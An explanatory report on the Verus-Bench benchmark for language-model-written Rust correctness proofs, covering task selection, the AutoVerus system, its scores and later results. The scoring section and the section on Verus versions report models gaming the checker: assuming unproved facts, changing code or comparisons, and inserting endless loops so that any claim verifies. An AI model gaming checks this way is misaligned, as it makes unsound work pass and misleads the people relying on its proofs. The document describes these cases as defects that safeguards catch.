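# Verus-Bench: a benchmark for correctness proofs of Rust code written by language models

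## What a Verus-Bench task is and how the 150 tasks were chosen

Verus-Bench is a benchmark of 150 small Rust programs, each with a formal specification that states exactly what the program must compute. A language model has to add the hints that let a checking tool called Verus prove that the program meets its specification. The code is already written, so the benchmark measures proof writing, not programming. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark in September 2024, along with a proof-writing system of the same name that solved 137 of the 150 tasks. The thirteen authors worked at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Columbia University, the University of California, Irvine, and Microsoft Research. The paper appeared at the programming languages conference OOPSLA in October 2025 and won a Distinguished Artifact Award, according to the project page, Microsoft's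 *AutoVerus*.

Verification checks a program for every permitted input without running it, whereas testing checks only the results for the inputs that are tried. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) reports that Amazon already uses Verus on critical Rust code, including key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine in its cloud service. The obstacle to wider use is the labour involved. In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) wrote verified solutions to 50 beginners' exercises in Dafny, a language with a similar verifier. Two of them spent about 220 hours on this, even though they had working Python solutions to work from. If language models could write the proofs, far more software might get verified.

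### How Verus checks a program

*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool of the same name for verifying Rust programs. Chris Hawblitzel of Microsoft Research co-wrote both that paper and Verus-Bench. A Verus file holds executable code, its specification and the proof annotations, all in Rust syntax with a few added keywords.

The official Verus guide illustrates specifications with a function that multiplies a number by eight, by doubling it three times. Its input is an 8-bit integer, which holds only values from −128 to 127, so an input of 100 would overflow at the first doubling. A precondition, `requires -16 <= x1 < 16`, excludes such inputs. A postcondition, `ensures x8 == 8 * x1`, specifies the result. Verus assumes the precondition holds when it checks the function's body, and it checks at every call that the argument is in the permitted range. When Verus checks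 code that calls the function, it uses only the postcondition, not the body. This lets Verus verify each function separately, which keeps the individual proofs small.

Verus checks the code by turning it and its annotations into logical formulas and passing them to Z3, an automatic reasoning program of the kind called an SMT solver. Z3 can prove simple facts about integers and true-or-false values without help. It usually cannot carry out a proof by induction, and it fails to prove some facts about collections that a person would find obvious. Proof annotations help the solver in these cases. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before a loop starts and after every pass through it. An `assert` states an intermediate fact for the solver to prove and then use. A lemma, which Verus calls a proof function, is a separately proved statement that other proofs can use.

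Verus erases the specification and the annotations before compilation, so they add no runtime overhead. Rust's type system already controls which parts of a program may change which pieces of memory, so proofs mostly don't have to cover this.

In Verus, the `assume` statement makes the solver accept a fact without proof. Programmers use it as a placeholder while writing a proof, but it can make any proof worthless. After `assume(false)`, for example, Verus will accept that 2 + 2 = 5. Yang and colleagues therefore count only safe proofs, which leave the code and specification unchanged and assume nothing unproved.

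The ban on changing the code matters because a model can alter what a program does while simplifying it. In one of the benchmark's array programs, a loop sets a running sum to zero on its first pass and adds an array element on each later pass. Yang and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tended to move the zero assignment in front of the loop. The changed version is easier to reason about, but it also adds the array's first element, which the original skips, so a proof of it would not show that the original is correct.

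### A worked example: counting digits

Yang and colleagues explain the format with a task derived from number 764 in MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. The exercise is to write a function that counts the digits in a string. The Verus version uses a list of characters instead of a string.

The specification defines the right answer with a recursive function, `cnt_dig`. For an empty sequence, the function returns 0. For any other sequence, it returns the count for the sequence without its last character, plus 1 if that character is a digit. For the text "a7b2", this gives the count for "a7b" plus 1. The count for "a7b" is the count for "a7" plus 0, and so on down to the empty sequence, for a total of 2. Only the verifier uses this definition. The program that runs uses a loop, and the proof has to show that the loop produces the same count as `cnt_dig`.

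```rust
fn count_digits(text: &Vec<char>) -> (ret: usize)   // given
    ensures ret == cnt_dig(text@),                  // given: postcondition
{
    let mut count = 0;                              // given: digits so far
    let mut i = 0;                                  // given: characters read
    while i < text.len()                            // given
        invariant
            i <= text.len(),                        // MODEL WRITES THIS
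            count <= i,                             // MODEL WRITES THIS
            count == cnt_dig(text@.subrange(0, i as int)),  // MODEL WRITES THIS
    {
        if (text[i] as u8) >= 48                    // given: 48 is the code of '0'
            && (text[i] as u8) <= 57                // given: 57 is the code of '9'
        { count += 1; }                             // given
        i += 1;                                     // given
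        assert(text@.subrange(0, i - 1 as int)      // MODEL WRITES THIS
            == text@.subrange(0, i as int).drop_last());    // and this
    }
    assert(text@ == text@.subrange(0, i as int));   // MODEL WRITES THIS
    count                                           // given
}
```

The model receives the definition of `cnt_dig` and every line marked "given". It must supply the three loop invariants and the two asserts. `text@` stands for the list as a mathematical sequence, and `subrange(0, i)` for its first *i* characters.

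According to the *Loops and invariants* chapter of the Verus guide, Verus checks a loop as if it were a separate function, isolated from the code around it. The invariants must therefore include everything the proof needs to carry from one pass to the next. For a text of four characters, the invariants must hold five times, before each of the four passes and after the last.

The main invariant is that `count` equals the number of digits among the first *i* characters. It holds at the start, when both numbers are zero. If it still holds when *i* reaches the end of the text, the function has counted every digit. The loop stops only when `i < text.len()` is false. Together with the second invariant, `i <= text.len()`, this proves that *i* equals the length of the text. Using `i < text.len()` as the invariant would fail, because it is false after the final pass.

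The invariant `count <= i` shows that adding 1 to `count` cannot overflow. `count` is a machine integer, and Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* states that every arithmetic operation in executable code needs a proof that its result fits. Inside the loop, *i* is less than the length of the text, which has the same machine type as `count`. If `count` is at most *i*, then `count + 1` is at most the length, so it fits. The other invariant already implies `count <= i`, since *i* characters cannot contain more than *i* digits, but proving this from the recursive definition takes an induction over the length of the sequence. The solver will not find that induction by itself, so the proof states the bound as an invariant.

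That leaves the two asserts. Before the last pass over "a7b2", the solver has the fact that the first three characters contain one digit. The loop then reads "2", `count` becomes 2 and *i* becomes 4, and Verus must establish that the first four characters contain two digits. By the definition of `cnt_dig`, the count for the first four characters is the count for those four with the last one dropped, plus 1, but the known fact is about the first three characters. "The first four without the last" and "the first three" are the same sequence, but they are expressed through different operations, and Verus' *Specification libraries* warns that the solver will in general not recognise such sequences as equal. Verus leaves many facts about collections switched off, because trying them all would slow the solver down.

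Inside an assert, Verus checks `==` between two sequences by comparing them element by element, as Verus' *Equality via extensionality* describes. The assert in the loop body uses this comparison to connect the old count to the new one. The assert after the loop connects the invariant, which concerns the first *i* characters, to the postcondition, which concerns the whole text. When *i* equals the length, these are the same sequence, but Verus again needs an assert to compare them.

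The mathematics here is not deep, but it is hard to foresee where the solver will get stuck. Yang and colleagues remark that newcomers and language models can both struggle to understand why the asserts, and even the `@` sign, are needed. The program does not compile without the `@` because Rust's own list type has no `subrange` for use in specifications.

### Where the tasks came from

In 2024 Verus was about three years old, and Yang and colleagues found fewer than ten GitHub projects that used it, compared with hundreds for older tools such as Lean and Dafny. The Verus projects were large systems. The team tried to extract single-function tasks from them but gave up because the functions depended on too much surrounding code and specification. Instead, they mainly translated tasks from collections in other languages.

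| Source | Candidates | Left out | Tasks kept | Lines of code | Lines of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-DFY-153 | 153 | 67 trivial, 8 untranslatable | 78 | 1,333 | 700 |
| CloverBench | 39 | 21 trivial, 4 with weaker specifications, 3 that no longer verify | 11 | 175 | 80 |
| Diffy | 69 | 31 with non-linear arithmetic | 38 | 951 | 265 |
| Miscellaneous | – | – | 23 | 390 | 207 |
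| Total | | | 150 | 2,849 | 1,252 |

Of the 150 tasks, 78 come from MBPP, a set of around 1,000 crowd-sourced exercises that a beginner in Python should be able to solve. They reached Verus-Bench through a set of verified Dafny programs built by Md Rakib Hossain Misu and colleagues. Misu's team started from 427 MBPP exercises whose solutions people had inspected by hand, removed 82 that relied on features peculiar to Python, and drew 228 at random from the rest. They solved 50 in Dafny themselves and gave the other 178 to language models. GPT-4 produced acceptable verified solutions for 103, bringing the total to 153. Since people wrote only 50 of these, at least 28 of the 78 tasks in Verus-Bench must come from programs and specifications that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers then reviewed. Misu, the first author of the Dafny study, also worked on Verus-Bench.

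CloverBench is a set of textbook-style programs. *Clover* (2023) describes it as hand-crafted and says each program must have a single method and precise specifications. It held 60 Dafny programs when Yang and colleagues used it, and its developers had already translated 39 of them into Verus. Three of the translations failed under the newest version of Verus, which suggests that a proof's validity can depend on the version of the checker.

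Diffy is a set of C programs that tests reasoning about arrays and loops. It comes from the 2021 edition of SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools. Most of the programs contain several loops, so proving them correct is almost entirely a matter of finding good loop invariants. The MBPP and miscellaneous tasks more often need asserts and lemmas. The Diffy tasks are also the longest in the benchmark, averaging 25 lines of code, compared with 17 for those from MBPP.

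The miscellaneous tasks come from Verus tutorials and libraries. They include bubble sort, binary search and the Fibonacci sequence, along with some programs chosen for awkward features such as nested loops.

### What "non-trivial" means, and what is missing

Yang and colleagues call their tasks non-trivial, meaning that Verus cannot prove them without proof annotations. They rejected 88 trivial tasks, 67 from the MBPP collection and 21 from CloverBench, about a third of all the candidates from the three translated collections. If these had stayed in, a system that did nothing would have scored points for them.

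The bar for "non-trivial" is still low. A program that needs only one obvious loop invariant meets it, as does one that needs a chain of lemmas. The label also depends on the verifier. The same program might need annotations in Verus and none in Dafny, because the designers of Verus prioritized speed, which sometimes means asking the user for extra hints. "Non-trivial" therefore guarantees that each task requires some annotations, but doesn't measure how hard they are to write.

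The average task has 19 lines of code and about 8 lines of specification. A typical proof is around 10 lines, according to the project's leaderboard page, Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard*. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes the tasks as small algorithmic programs and gives binary search as an example.

The benchmark omits several kinds of program. The eight MBPP exercises that the team could not translate used features such as floating-point numbers and strings, which Rust or Verus did not support well. The 31 rejected Diffy programs required non-linear arithmetic, such as expanding (*i* + 1)³ into *i*³ + 3*i*² + 3*i* + 1. Yang and colleagues excluded them because such reasoning is not the focus of systems verification. That is a fair reason for a benchmark aimed at systems programmers, but it removes a type of problem for which Verus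 provides special forms of assert, presumably because the solver needs the help. The benchmark also omits iterators, a common way of writing loops in Rust, which Verus had only recently begun to support.

The most important omission is large systems. Verus exists mainly to verify low-level systems code, but nothing in Verus-Bench resembles an operating system or a storage engine. Yang and colleagues write that the 150 tasks cannot represent many of the proofs such code requires, and may not represent all small proofs either. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a later collection by some of the same researchers, draws 849 tasks from real verified systems, and its files average around 950 lines.

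### Precautions against bias and leakage

Yang and colleagues split their team early to avoid unintentionally favouring AutoVerus when building the benchmark. Those who designed AutoVerus took no part in setting up the MBPP and CloverBench tasks, which make up 89 of the 150. The split did not cover the other 61, and they acknowledge that AutoVerus's designers already knew some of the Diffy and miscellaneous tasks among them. They say they tried not to tune the system to particular tasks, and none of the worked examples in its prompts comes from the benchmark.

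Another concern is leakage, since a model trained on the solutions could reproduce them, and its score would then measure memory. Misu and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had trained on the MBPP exercises and their Python solutions. But Python solutions don't contain the loop invariants and Verus asserts that a model must write here. Yang and colleagues translated the 116 tasks from MBPP and Diffy into Verus themselves, so Verus proofs of those tasks are very unlikely to have circulated earlier. Dafny proofs of the MBPP tasks did exist, and their invariants would give some help to a model that had trained on them, though not with the extra hints that Verus requires.

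In the version of the paper published in 2025, the authors judge the leakage to be minimal, except for three tasks from the Verus tutorial. One is `lemma_len_intersect`, which states that the intersection of two finite sets is no larger than the first set. The tutorial prints the complete proof and explains each step. Another is `tail_triangle`, a recursive function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the tutorial also includes its finished proof. The three tasks make up 2 percent of the benchmark, too few to affect the results of 2024 models much. This argument does not apply to models trained later, because the benchmark itself was public by then.

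## How AutoVerus writes proofs and what it scored in the original study

Yang, the benchmark paper's first author, estimates in the lecture slides *(Auto)Verus* that the few existing Verus projects contain about 100,000 lines of code, too little to train a model on. AutoVerus therefore leaves the language model unchanged and supplies the missing expertise through detailed prompts and ordinary software that checks and recombines the model's output. The main experiments used OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

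AutoVerus is designed to imitate how people write Verus proofs. Several of Verus' developers told the team that they repeatedly run Verus, decide which error to tackle and edit the proof. AutoVerus first generates loop invariants, then refines them, then repairs any remaining errors. Each step uses one or more agents, meaning calls to the model with a prompt written for one narrow job.

### What counts as a pass

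Yang and colleagues count a proof as correct if it compiles, is safe and passes Verus without errors. A task without a correct proof gets no partial credit.

Verus cannot enforce the safety condition because it checks only the file it receives, without the original task. The team therefore wrote a separate tool, Lynette, to compare the two files. Lynette parses both into syntax trees, deletes the specifications and annotations, and requires the remaining code to be identical. It also compares the preconditions and postconditions, since a model could otherwise weaken what it has to prove. Finally, it searches for `assume` and the similar statement `admit`.

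Yang gives examples of what this catches. In one, Verus could not prove the invariant `result.len() <= i`, and the model's next version assumed it at the end of the loop. In another, the program was supposed to collect the elements of a list no larger than `e`, and the model changed the comparison `v[i] <= e` to `v[i] > e`.

In the run that produced the main results, GPT-4o wrote 2,637 candidate proofs, and Lynette rejected 326 of them (12.4 percent) as unsafe. Scoring with Verus alone could have counted some of these as successes. The rules for the benchmark's public leaderboard, set out in Microsoft's *Submit Your Results*, also ban the `external_body` attribute, which makes Verus accept a function's specification without checking its body.

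### Generating and merging loop invariants

The first agent writes only loop invariants and leaves asserts and lemmas for later. Its prompt includes advice to describe the initial value of every variable the loop reads and the value of every variable the loop writes, and to use specification functions and lemmas where they help. For every task, the prompt also contains the same three toy programs with finished proofs.

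The agent produces five candidates. AutoVerus tries a few mechanical fixes, such as changing `v[i]` to `v[i as int]` when Verus reports a type error, then discards candidates that are unsafe or still do not compile. If any remaining candidate verifies, the task is done. Otherwise, AutoVerus ranks them by how many functions Verus verified and breaks ties by the number of errors. Each loop counts as a function, so a function with four loops can score up to 5.

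AutoVerus then tries to combine candidates. Yang and colleagues show this with a four-loop program from Diffy, whose last loop adds up an array `b` of *N* elements, all equal to 1. None of the five candidates was correct, and two did not compile. The best of the others scored 4, with two errors in the last loop. Its invariants there included the length of `b` but left out the precondition that *N* is below 1,000, so Verus could not rule out an overflow in the sum. A lower-ranked candidate had the limit on *N* but not the length of `b`, so Verus could not rule out a read past the end of the array. The program verifies with the merged invariants, which include both facts.

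AutoVerus starts with the top-ranked candidate and merges in the others one at a time, instead of trying every combination. It keeps a merge only if the score improves. Lynette carries out the merges, using the executable code that all candidates share to line up their annotations. For 14 tasks, merging produced a correct proof even though no single candidate was correct.

### Deleting wrong annotations with Houdini

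A candidate proof can also fail because of a single false invariant, even if its other invariants would have sufficed. Testing every subset of the annotations is impractical, since 20 annotations have more than a million subsets. AutoVerus instead uses the Houdini algorithm, which Flanagan and Leino developed for a Java checker (*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, 2000). Houdini runs the verifier on all the annotations together, deletes those the verifier could not prove, and repeats this until the verifier can prove all that remain.

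*Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (Betts, Chong and colleagues, 2016) includes a loop in which two variables, *i* and *j*, start at 0. While *i* < 100, each pass adds 1 to *i* and 2 to *j*. Suppose a model proposes four invariants: *j* = 2*i*, *j* ≤ 200, *i* = 0 and *j* ≤ 2. All four are true at the start. To check that a pass preserves them, the verifier assumes that all four hold before the pass.

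| Round | Invariants assumed | Invariant that fails after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *j* = 2*i*, *j* ≤ 200, *i* = 0, *j* ≤ 2 | *i* = 0, since *i* is now 1 |
| 2 | *j* = 2*i*, *j* ≤ 200, *j* ≤ 2 | *j* ≤ 2, since *j* can go from 2 to 4 |
| 3 | *j* = 2*i*, *j* ≤ 200 | none |

The false invariant *j* ≤ 2 survives the first round only because the verifier still assumes *i* = 0, so one round is not enough. The two invariants left at the end are enough to prove that *j* is 200 when the loop stops.

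Every round except the last deletes at least one annotation, so Houdini runs for at most one more round than there are annotations. Flanagan and Leino state that the result is always the unique largest subset that the checker accepts. Houdini will therefore keep any sufficient set of provable annotations among the candidates.

Houdini cannot add invariants, though, and it will delete a true one if proving it requires another that nobody proposed. In the loop above, *j* ≤ 200 would fail without *j* = 2*i*, because the verifier could not rule out a case where *i* is small and *j* is already 200.

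Houdini had already proved useful with language models. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (2023) describes Loopy, a system that pools the invariants from several model outputs and uses Houdini to look for a subset that works. AutoVerus applies Houdini in all three phases, to every candidate that compiles and is safe. Houdini contributed to 16 of the solved tasks.

### Refining the invariants

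If no proof has succeeded yet, AutoVerus passes the best candidate through four more agents, each of which looks for one common mistake:

- The constant-propagation agent copies preconditions about unchanging inputs into every loop. In the Diffy example, it would have added the missing limit on *N*.
- The array-length agent adds the length of every array that a loop uses.
- The quantifier agent checks statements about ranges of elements. An invariant might cover only the elements before position *i* when the loop also needs to know about those it has yet to read.
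- The conditional-invariant agent looks for statements that hold on some passes only. In the program that resets its sum to zero on the first pass, for example, a bound on the sum may hold only after that pass.

The agents run in this order, from simplest to most complex, and each produces one new version. AutoVerus keeps the version if it compiles, is safe and verifies at least as many functions as before. Of the 22 tasks solved in this phase, the conditional-invariant agent completed ten and the constant-propagation agent six. The other two completed three each.

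### Repairing one error at a time

Verus isolates loops from the surrounding code, which saves time but makes proofs harder. AutoVerus switches this isolation off before the repair phase, and this change alone solved five tasks.

For the rest, AutoVerus runs up to ten rounds of repair. Each round picks one error from Verus' report and sends the program, the details of the error and advice on fixing that type of error to one of ten specialised agents. Type errors come first, because Verus cannot check a program that does not compile. Possible overflows and out-of-range indexes come next, because Verus stops trying to prove anything that involves an expression with such an error. Invariants that fail before the loop starts, which are often easy to fix, come third. AutoVerus takes the remaining errors in the order Verus reports them.

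AutoVerus accepts a repair if it improves the score. It also accepts one that removes the target error without reducing the number of verified functions, even if new errors appear. If a round fails, the next agent produces five attempts instead of three. After several failures on the same error, AutoVerus deletes the annotation that causes it.

Yang and colleagues follow one run on a program that lists the first *n* Fibonacci numbers. The precondition guarantees that the *n*th number fits in a 32-bit integer. The run took five rounds:

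1. An invariant stated that the list always has *n* elements, but before the loop it has two. The agent deleted the invariant.
2. Verus could not rule out an overflow when the program adds two numbers to get the next one. The agent wrote an assert that the sum fits, and supported it with a new lemma, that Fibonacci numbers never decrease. The next number is then no larger than the *n*th, which fits.
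3. The loop now verified, but the lemma did not. An agent split the lemma's claim into smaller steps.
4. Verus could not prove one of those steps, that each Fibonacci number is at least as large as the one before. The agent found no good repair.
5. A second attempt at the same error added the missing reason. Each number is the sum of the previous two, and neither of those is negative. The agent also set aside the smallest cases, where there are no two previous numbers, and Verus accepted the proof.

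The lemma appears nowhere in the task, so GPT-4o had to invent it, although the agent's prompt included a suggestion to consider whether a series always increases. AutoVerus finds a correct proof of this program in only about half of its runs. If the runs are independent, three attempts raise the chance of success to almost 90 percent.

The 37 tasks solved in the repair phase took 3.5 rounds on average, with a median of 2. Failed asserts were by far the most frequent target, and the agents assigned to them reduced the number of such failures only 47.9 percent of the time.

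### The scores

Yang and colleagues gave AutoVerus up to three complete runs per task. It solved 137 tasks (91.3 percent of the benchmark), 122 of them on the first run, 10 on the second and 5 on the third, so its score for a single attempt is 81.3 percent. Retrying takes no human effort, because Verus checks proofs automatically, but the number of attempts matters when comparing AutoVerus with other systems.

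| Source | Tasks | Solved by generation | Solved by refinement | Solved by repair | AutoVerus total | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloverBench | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Diffy | 38 | 26 | 12 | 0 | 38 | 5 |
| MBPP | 78 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 68 | 43 |
| Miscellaneous | 23 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 | 11 |
| Total | 150 | 78 | 22 | 37 | 137 | 67 |

AutoVerus solved all the Diffy tasks without repair. It relied on repair much more for the MBPP exercises, which more often need asserts or lemmas even though they look easier as programming problems.

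AutoVerus made an average of 8.8 model calls per task, and running the whole suite cost about $37, or roughly 25 cents per task. These figures are for a 2024 model and a 2024 version of Verus. In *ExVerus*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-ran AutoVerus with GPT-4o on a July 2025 version of Verus, and it solved only 39.0 percent of 146 tasks. They attribute the low score to the change of version.

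The last column of the table shows a baseline that called GPT-4o repeatedly for up to ten minutes per task, with five outputs per call. Its prompt summarised the advice from all of AutoVerus's agents. The team also deliberately gave it an advantage by including the answers to four complicated tasks from the benchmark in the prompt. The baseline still solved only 67 tasks, or 44.7 percent.

AutoVerus solved 67 tasks with a limit of 22 seconds or 2 calls per task, while the direct-prompting baseline needed 458 seconds or 59 calls to solve as many, so AutoVerus's extra attempts do not explain the gap. The difference was largest on Diffy, where the baseline solved 5 of 38 tasks and AutoVerus's generation phase alone solved 26. Both used the same model and the same number of outputs per call, so much of that difference probably comes from filtering, merging and Houdini.

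### Which parts did the work

The baseline never saw Verus' error messages, so comparing AutoVerus with it cannot show whether AutoVerus needs ten specialised repair agents or whether any agent with access to the errors would be enough. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave the 37 tasks that AutoVerus had solved by repair to one general agent, which saw the full error report and decided what to fix. It started from the same unfinished proofs, with loop isolation already off, and had the same limit of three attempts with ten rounds each. It solved 17 tasks. Five of the 37 needed only the change in loop isolation, so the general agent probably repaired only about 12 of the other 32.

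The team also varied the earlier phases, using the 100 tasks that AutoVerus had solved before repair. Merging the generation agent and the four refinement agents into one agent with a combined prompt reduced the number of solved tasks by 7. Asking the model to choose its own best output, instead of ranking the outputs by Verus' results, reduced it by 12. The toy examples in the first prompt mattered more. Of the 78 tasks that the generation phase had solved, AutoVerus solved 67 without the first example, 69 without the second, and only 48 without the third.

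All these tests favour the original design, because they use only tasks that it had already solved. AutoVerus's results vary randomly between runs, so even an unchanged copy might miss a few of these tasks. A loss of 7 tasks in 100 is therefore weak evidence, but losses of 20 in 37 and 30 in 78 are too large to explain by random variation.

To compare models, the team ran AutoVerus on a random sample of 30 tasks with the same mix of sources as the full benchmark. It solved 26 with GPT-4o, 26 with the older GPT-4-turbo and 18 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4-turbo took more than three times as long per task as GPT-4o. With GPT-3.5-turbo, AutoVerus solved 60 percent of the sample, while direct prompting of GPT-4o solved 44.7 percent of the full benchmark. The sample is small, but the results suggest that in 2024 the system built around a model could matter more than the choice of model.

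The study also used the sample to test temperature, which controls how varied a model's outputs are. GPT-4o solved 21 tasks at 0.1 and 26 at 1.0, the value used in the main experiments. More variety helps here because AutoVerus needs only one good candidate and can easily discard the bad ones.

### The 13 failures

Ten of the 13 unsolved tasks come from MBPP and three from the miscellaneous group. Yang and colleagues attribute six failures to arithmetic overflow, five to missing knowledge of Verus' library and two to complex logic.

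Task 170 from MBPP illustrates the overflow problem. The program adds up the elements of a list between two given positions, and Verus requires proof that the running sum always fits in its integer type. The sum can grow with every pass of the loop, so a fixed limit won't work as the invariant. But if every element lies between *L* and *U*, the sum of *k* elements lies between *kL* and *kU*, so the invariant can bound the sum by the number of elements added so far. AutoVerus did not find a suitable bound, although it handled overflow in the Fibonacci program, where the precondition already gives a limit.

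Yang and colleagues note that the successful proofs also contain loop invariants they do not need. One invariant in the Fibonacci proof includes the statement that 0 is at most 2. In AutoVerus, Houdini leaves such invariants in because it deletes only what Verus cannot prove. They do not make a proof wrong, but they make it longer to read and can slow down checking. Betts and colleagues saw an extreme slowdown in a checker that guesses invariants for graphics-card programs. It verified one program within 10 minutes without guessed invariants, but could not finish within 30 minutes with them.

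## What later scores show and how far they can be compared

AutoVerus scored 91.3 percent using GPT-4o, a 2024 version of Verus and up to three runs on each of 150 tasks. Later studies changed all of these conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini has since scored from 0 to 75 percent on Verus-Bench, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 46 to 88 percent. A score therefore means little without the number of tasks, the Verus version, the number of attempts and a description of the software around the model.

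### The number of attempts

Chen, Lu and colleagues trained open models to write Verus proofs in *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024). Several of these researchers also worked on Verus-Bench. They tested the models on 139 of its tasks, leaving out the 11 from CloverBench.

Their method, SAFE, addresses the shortage of Verus proofs by having models produce the training data. GPT-4o translated small programs into Rust that Verus supports, and models then wrote specifications for them. Given a long prompt full of advice, GPT-4o took a month of non-stop calls to find proofs for more than a thousand functions. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, on these proofs. The new model attempted the programs again, and every proof that Verus accepted went into the training data for the next version. After three rounds they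 had 9,706 verified programs. When the model eventually proved a program, its earlier failed proofs and Verus' error messages also became training examples for repair.

The study reports Accuracy@K, the share of tasks for which Verus accepts at least one of K sampled proofs:

| System, on 139 tasks | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 11.5% | 24.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o, long prompt | 25.9% | 41.0% | 46.8% |
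| DeepSeekCoder before training | 9.4% | 17.3% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeekCoder after SAFE | 43.2% | 54.0% | 59.7% |
| The same, with repair | – | – | 70.5% |

The trained model solves almost four times as many tasks as GPT-4o with the short prompt when each gets one attempt, and about a third more when each gets 100. The last row actually allows 110 proofs: ten first drafts and ten repairs of each. The paper's introduction gives 79.14 percent for this setting, but the results tables give 70.50 percent. The scores by source support the tables, since they add up to 98 of 139 tasks, or 70.5 percent (37 of 38 from Diffy, 46 of 78 from MBPP and 15 of 23 miscellaneous).

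AutoVerus solved 126 of these 139 tasks. In the same study, GPT-4o with direct prompting for up to ten minutes per task solved 59 (42.4 percent). This is close to the 43.9 percent that Chen and colleagues measured under similar conditions, with 100 attempts.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a much larger version of the same idea. A fine-tuned model receives only the start of a prompt, without the usual program, and generates both a program and its proof. To widen the range of proof techniques, Verus experts wrote almost 1,000 example programs based on the Verus tutorial, and the model wrote thousands of variations on each. Removing duplicates and failed proofs left 6.9 million verified programs. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on these programs and 4,557 examples from logs of Sonnet 4.5 proving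 programs as an agent.

With one attempt per task, Sonnet 4.5 solved 46 percent of all 150 tasks and the VeruSyn model solved 18 percent. With 100 attempts, VeruSyn moved ahead, with 75 percent to Sonnet 4.5's 72 percent. Another 500 attempts at repair raised VeruSyn to 83 percent and Sonnet 4.5 to 76 percent. The paper argues that the scores with many attempts matter more, because a user can keep sampling until a proof passes. This is a good argument when the model is cheap to run, but a weaker one when it is expensive.

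The standard for a pass may also have differed. The paper describes VeruSyn's cheat checker as looking for changed specifications, added assumptions and endless loops. Lynette compares the executable code, but the description of VeruSyn's checker doesn't include this step. If the evaluation relied on this checker alone, it may have accepted some proofs that AutoVerus would have rejected.

### The version of Verus

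Jun Yang and colleagues, who built the proof-repair system ExVerus, reported AutoVerus's drop to 39.0 percent on a newer Verus. They left out four of the 150 tasks, which no longer verify. To find out why AutoVerus's score had fallen, they also ran it with GPT-4o on two versions of Verus. It solved 75.3 percent with the August 2024 version and 52.7 percent with the July 2025 one.

They say AutoVerus scored lower with the newer version of Verus because its repair prompts refer to the older version's error messages and because the newer version rejects some proofs that the older one accepted. But the version change cannot explain the whole fall from AutoVerus's original single-run result of 81.3 percent, since AutoVerus scored below that even with the older version. With the newer version, it scored 52.7 percent in this test but 39.0 percent in the main experiments, so something else must have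 differed as well.

Verus changed again in autumn 2025. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, every loop now needs a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that shrinks with each pass and so proves that the loop ends. The digit-counting proof shown earlier would need one more line, `decreases text.len() - i`. The change closed a loophole that some models had used. They inserted an endless loop just before a function returned its result, and Verus then accepted any claim about the result because the program could never return it.

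These changes hurt systems that encode detailed knowledge of Verus. The table compares AutoVerus and ExVerus with a plain repair loop, which gives the model its failed proof and Verus's error message for up to ten rounds. The first two rows come from the VeruSyn study.

| Setup | Tasks | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 150 | – | 0% | 46% |
| 600 attempts, including repairs | 150 | – | 17% | 76% |
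| AutoVerus | 146 | 39.0% | 32.2% | 75.3% |
| Plain repair loop | 146 | 43.2% | 69.2% | 83.6% |
| ExVerus | 146 | 51.4% | 74.7% | 88.4% |

The plain loop beat AutoVerus with all five models that Jun Yang's team tried. In the original AutoVerus study, specialised repair agents had solved far more tasks than a general one. The reversal is probably due more to prompts written for an old version of Verus than to a general weakness of specialised agents.

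The results for o4-mini are harder to explain. It solved 17 percent of the tasks in 600 attempts in one study and 69.2 percent with ten rounds of repair in the other. The VeruSyn study used a later version of Verus and gave the model no worked examples. These differences probably matter for o4-mini, which often gets Verus syntax wrong, but neither study tested whether they account for the gap.

ExVerus aims to give the model more information than an error message does. The model writes a short script that uses Z3 to search for a counterexample, meaning values of the program's variables for which the failed proof step does not hold. In one Diffy program, the loop resets the sum to zero on its first pass. The proof contained the invariant `sum[0] <= i`, and Verus reported only that it did not hold before the loop. ExVerus found a counterexample with *i* = 0 and a sum of 1, which is possible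 because the sum can have any value before it is reset. The model changed the invariant to apply only when *i* > 0, and Verus accepted the proof. AutoVerus failed to fix this error in 16 repair attempts, although it had solved every Diffy task in 2024.

For errors in loop invariants, ExVerus uses Verus to confirm that a counterexample is real. It then generates several repairs and prioritizes those that rule out the most counterexamples. This method helps less when asserts are missing. With GPT-4o, ExVerus solved 18.2 percent of the Verus-Bench tasks that need asserts, and AutoVerus solved 39.4 percent.

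### Sampling error

Even under fixed conditions, 150 tasks give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. If they were a random sample of similar small programs, AutoVerus's 137 successes would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 86 to 95 percent. With Sonnet 4.5, ExVerus's lead over the plain loop is seven tasks out of 146. VeruSyn's lead over Sonnet 4.5 after 600 attempts is about ten out of 150. Comparing systems on the same tasks can detect smaller differences than the width of this interval suggests, but that requires knowing which tasks each system solved, not just how many.

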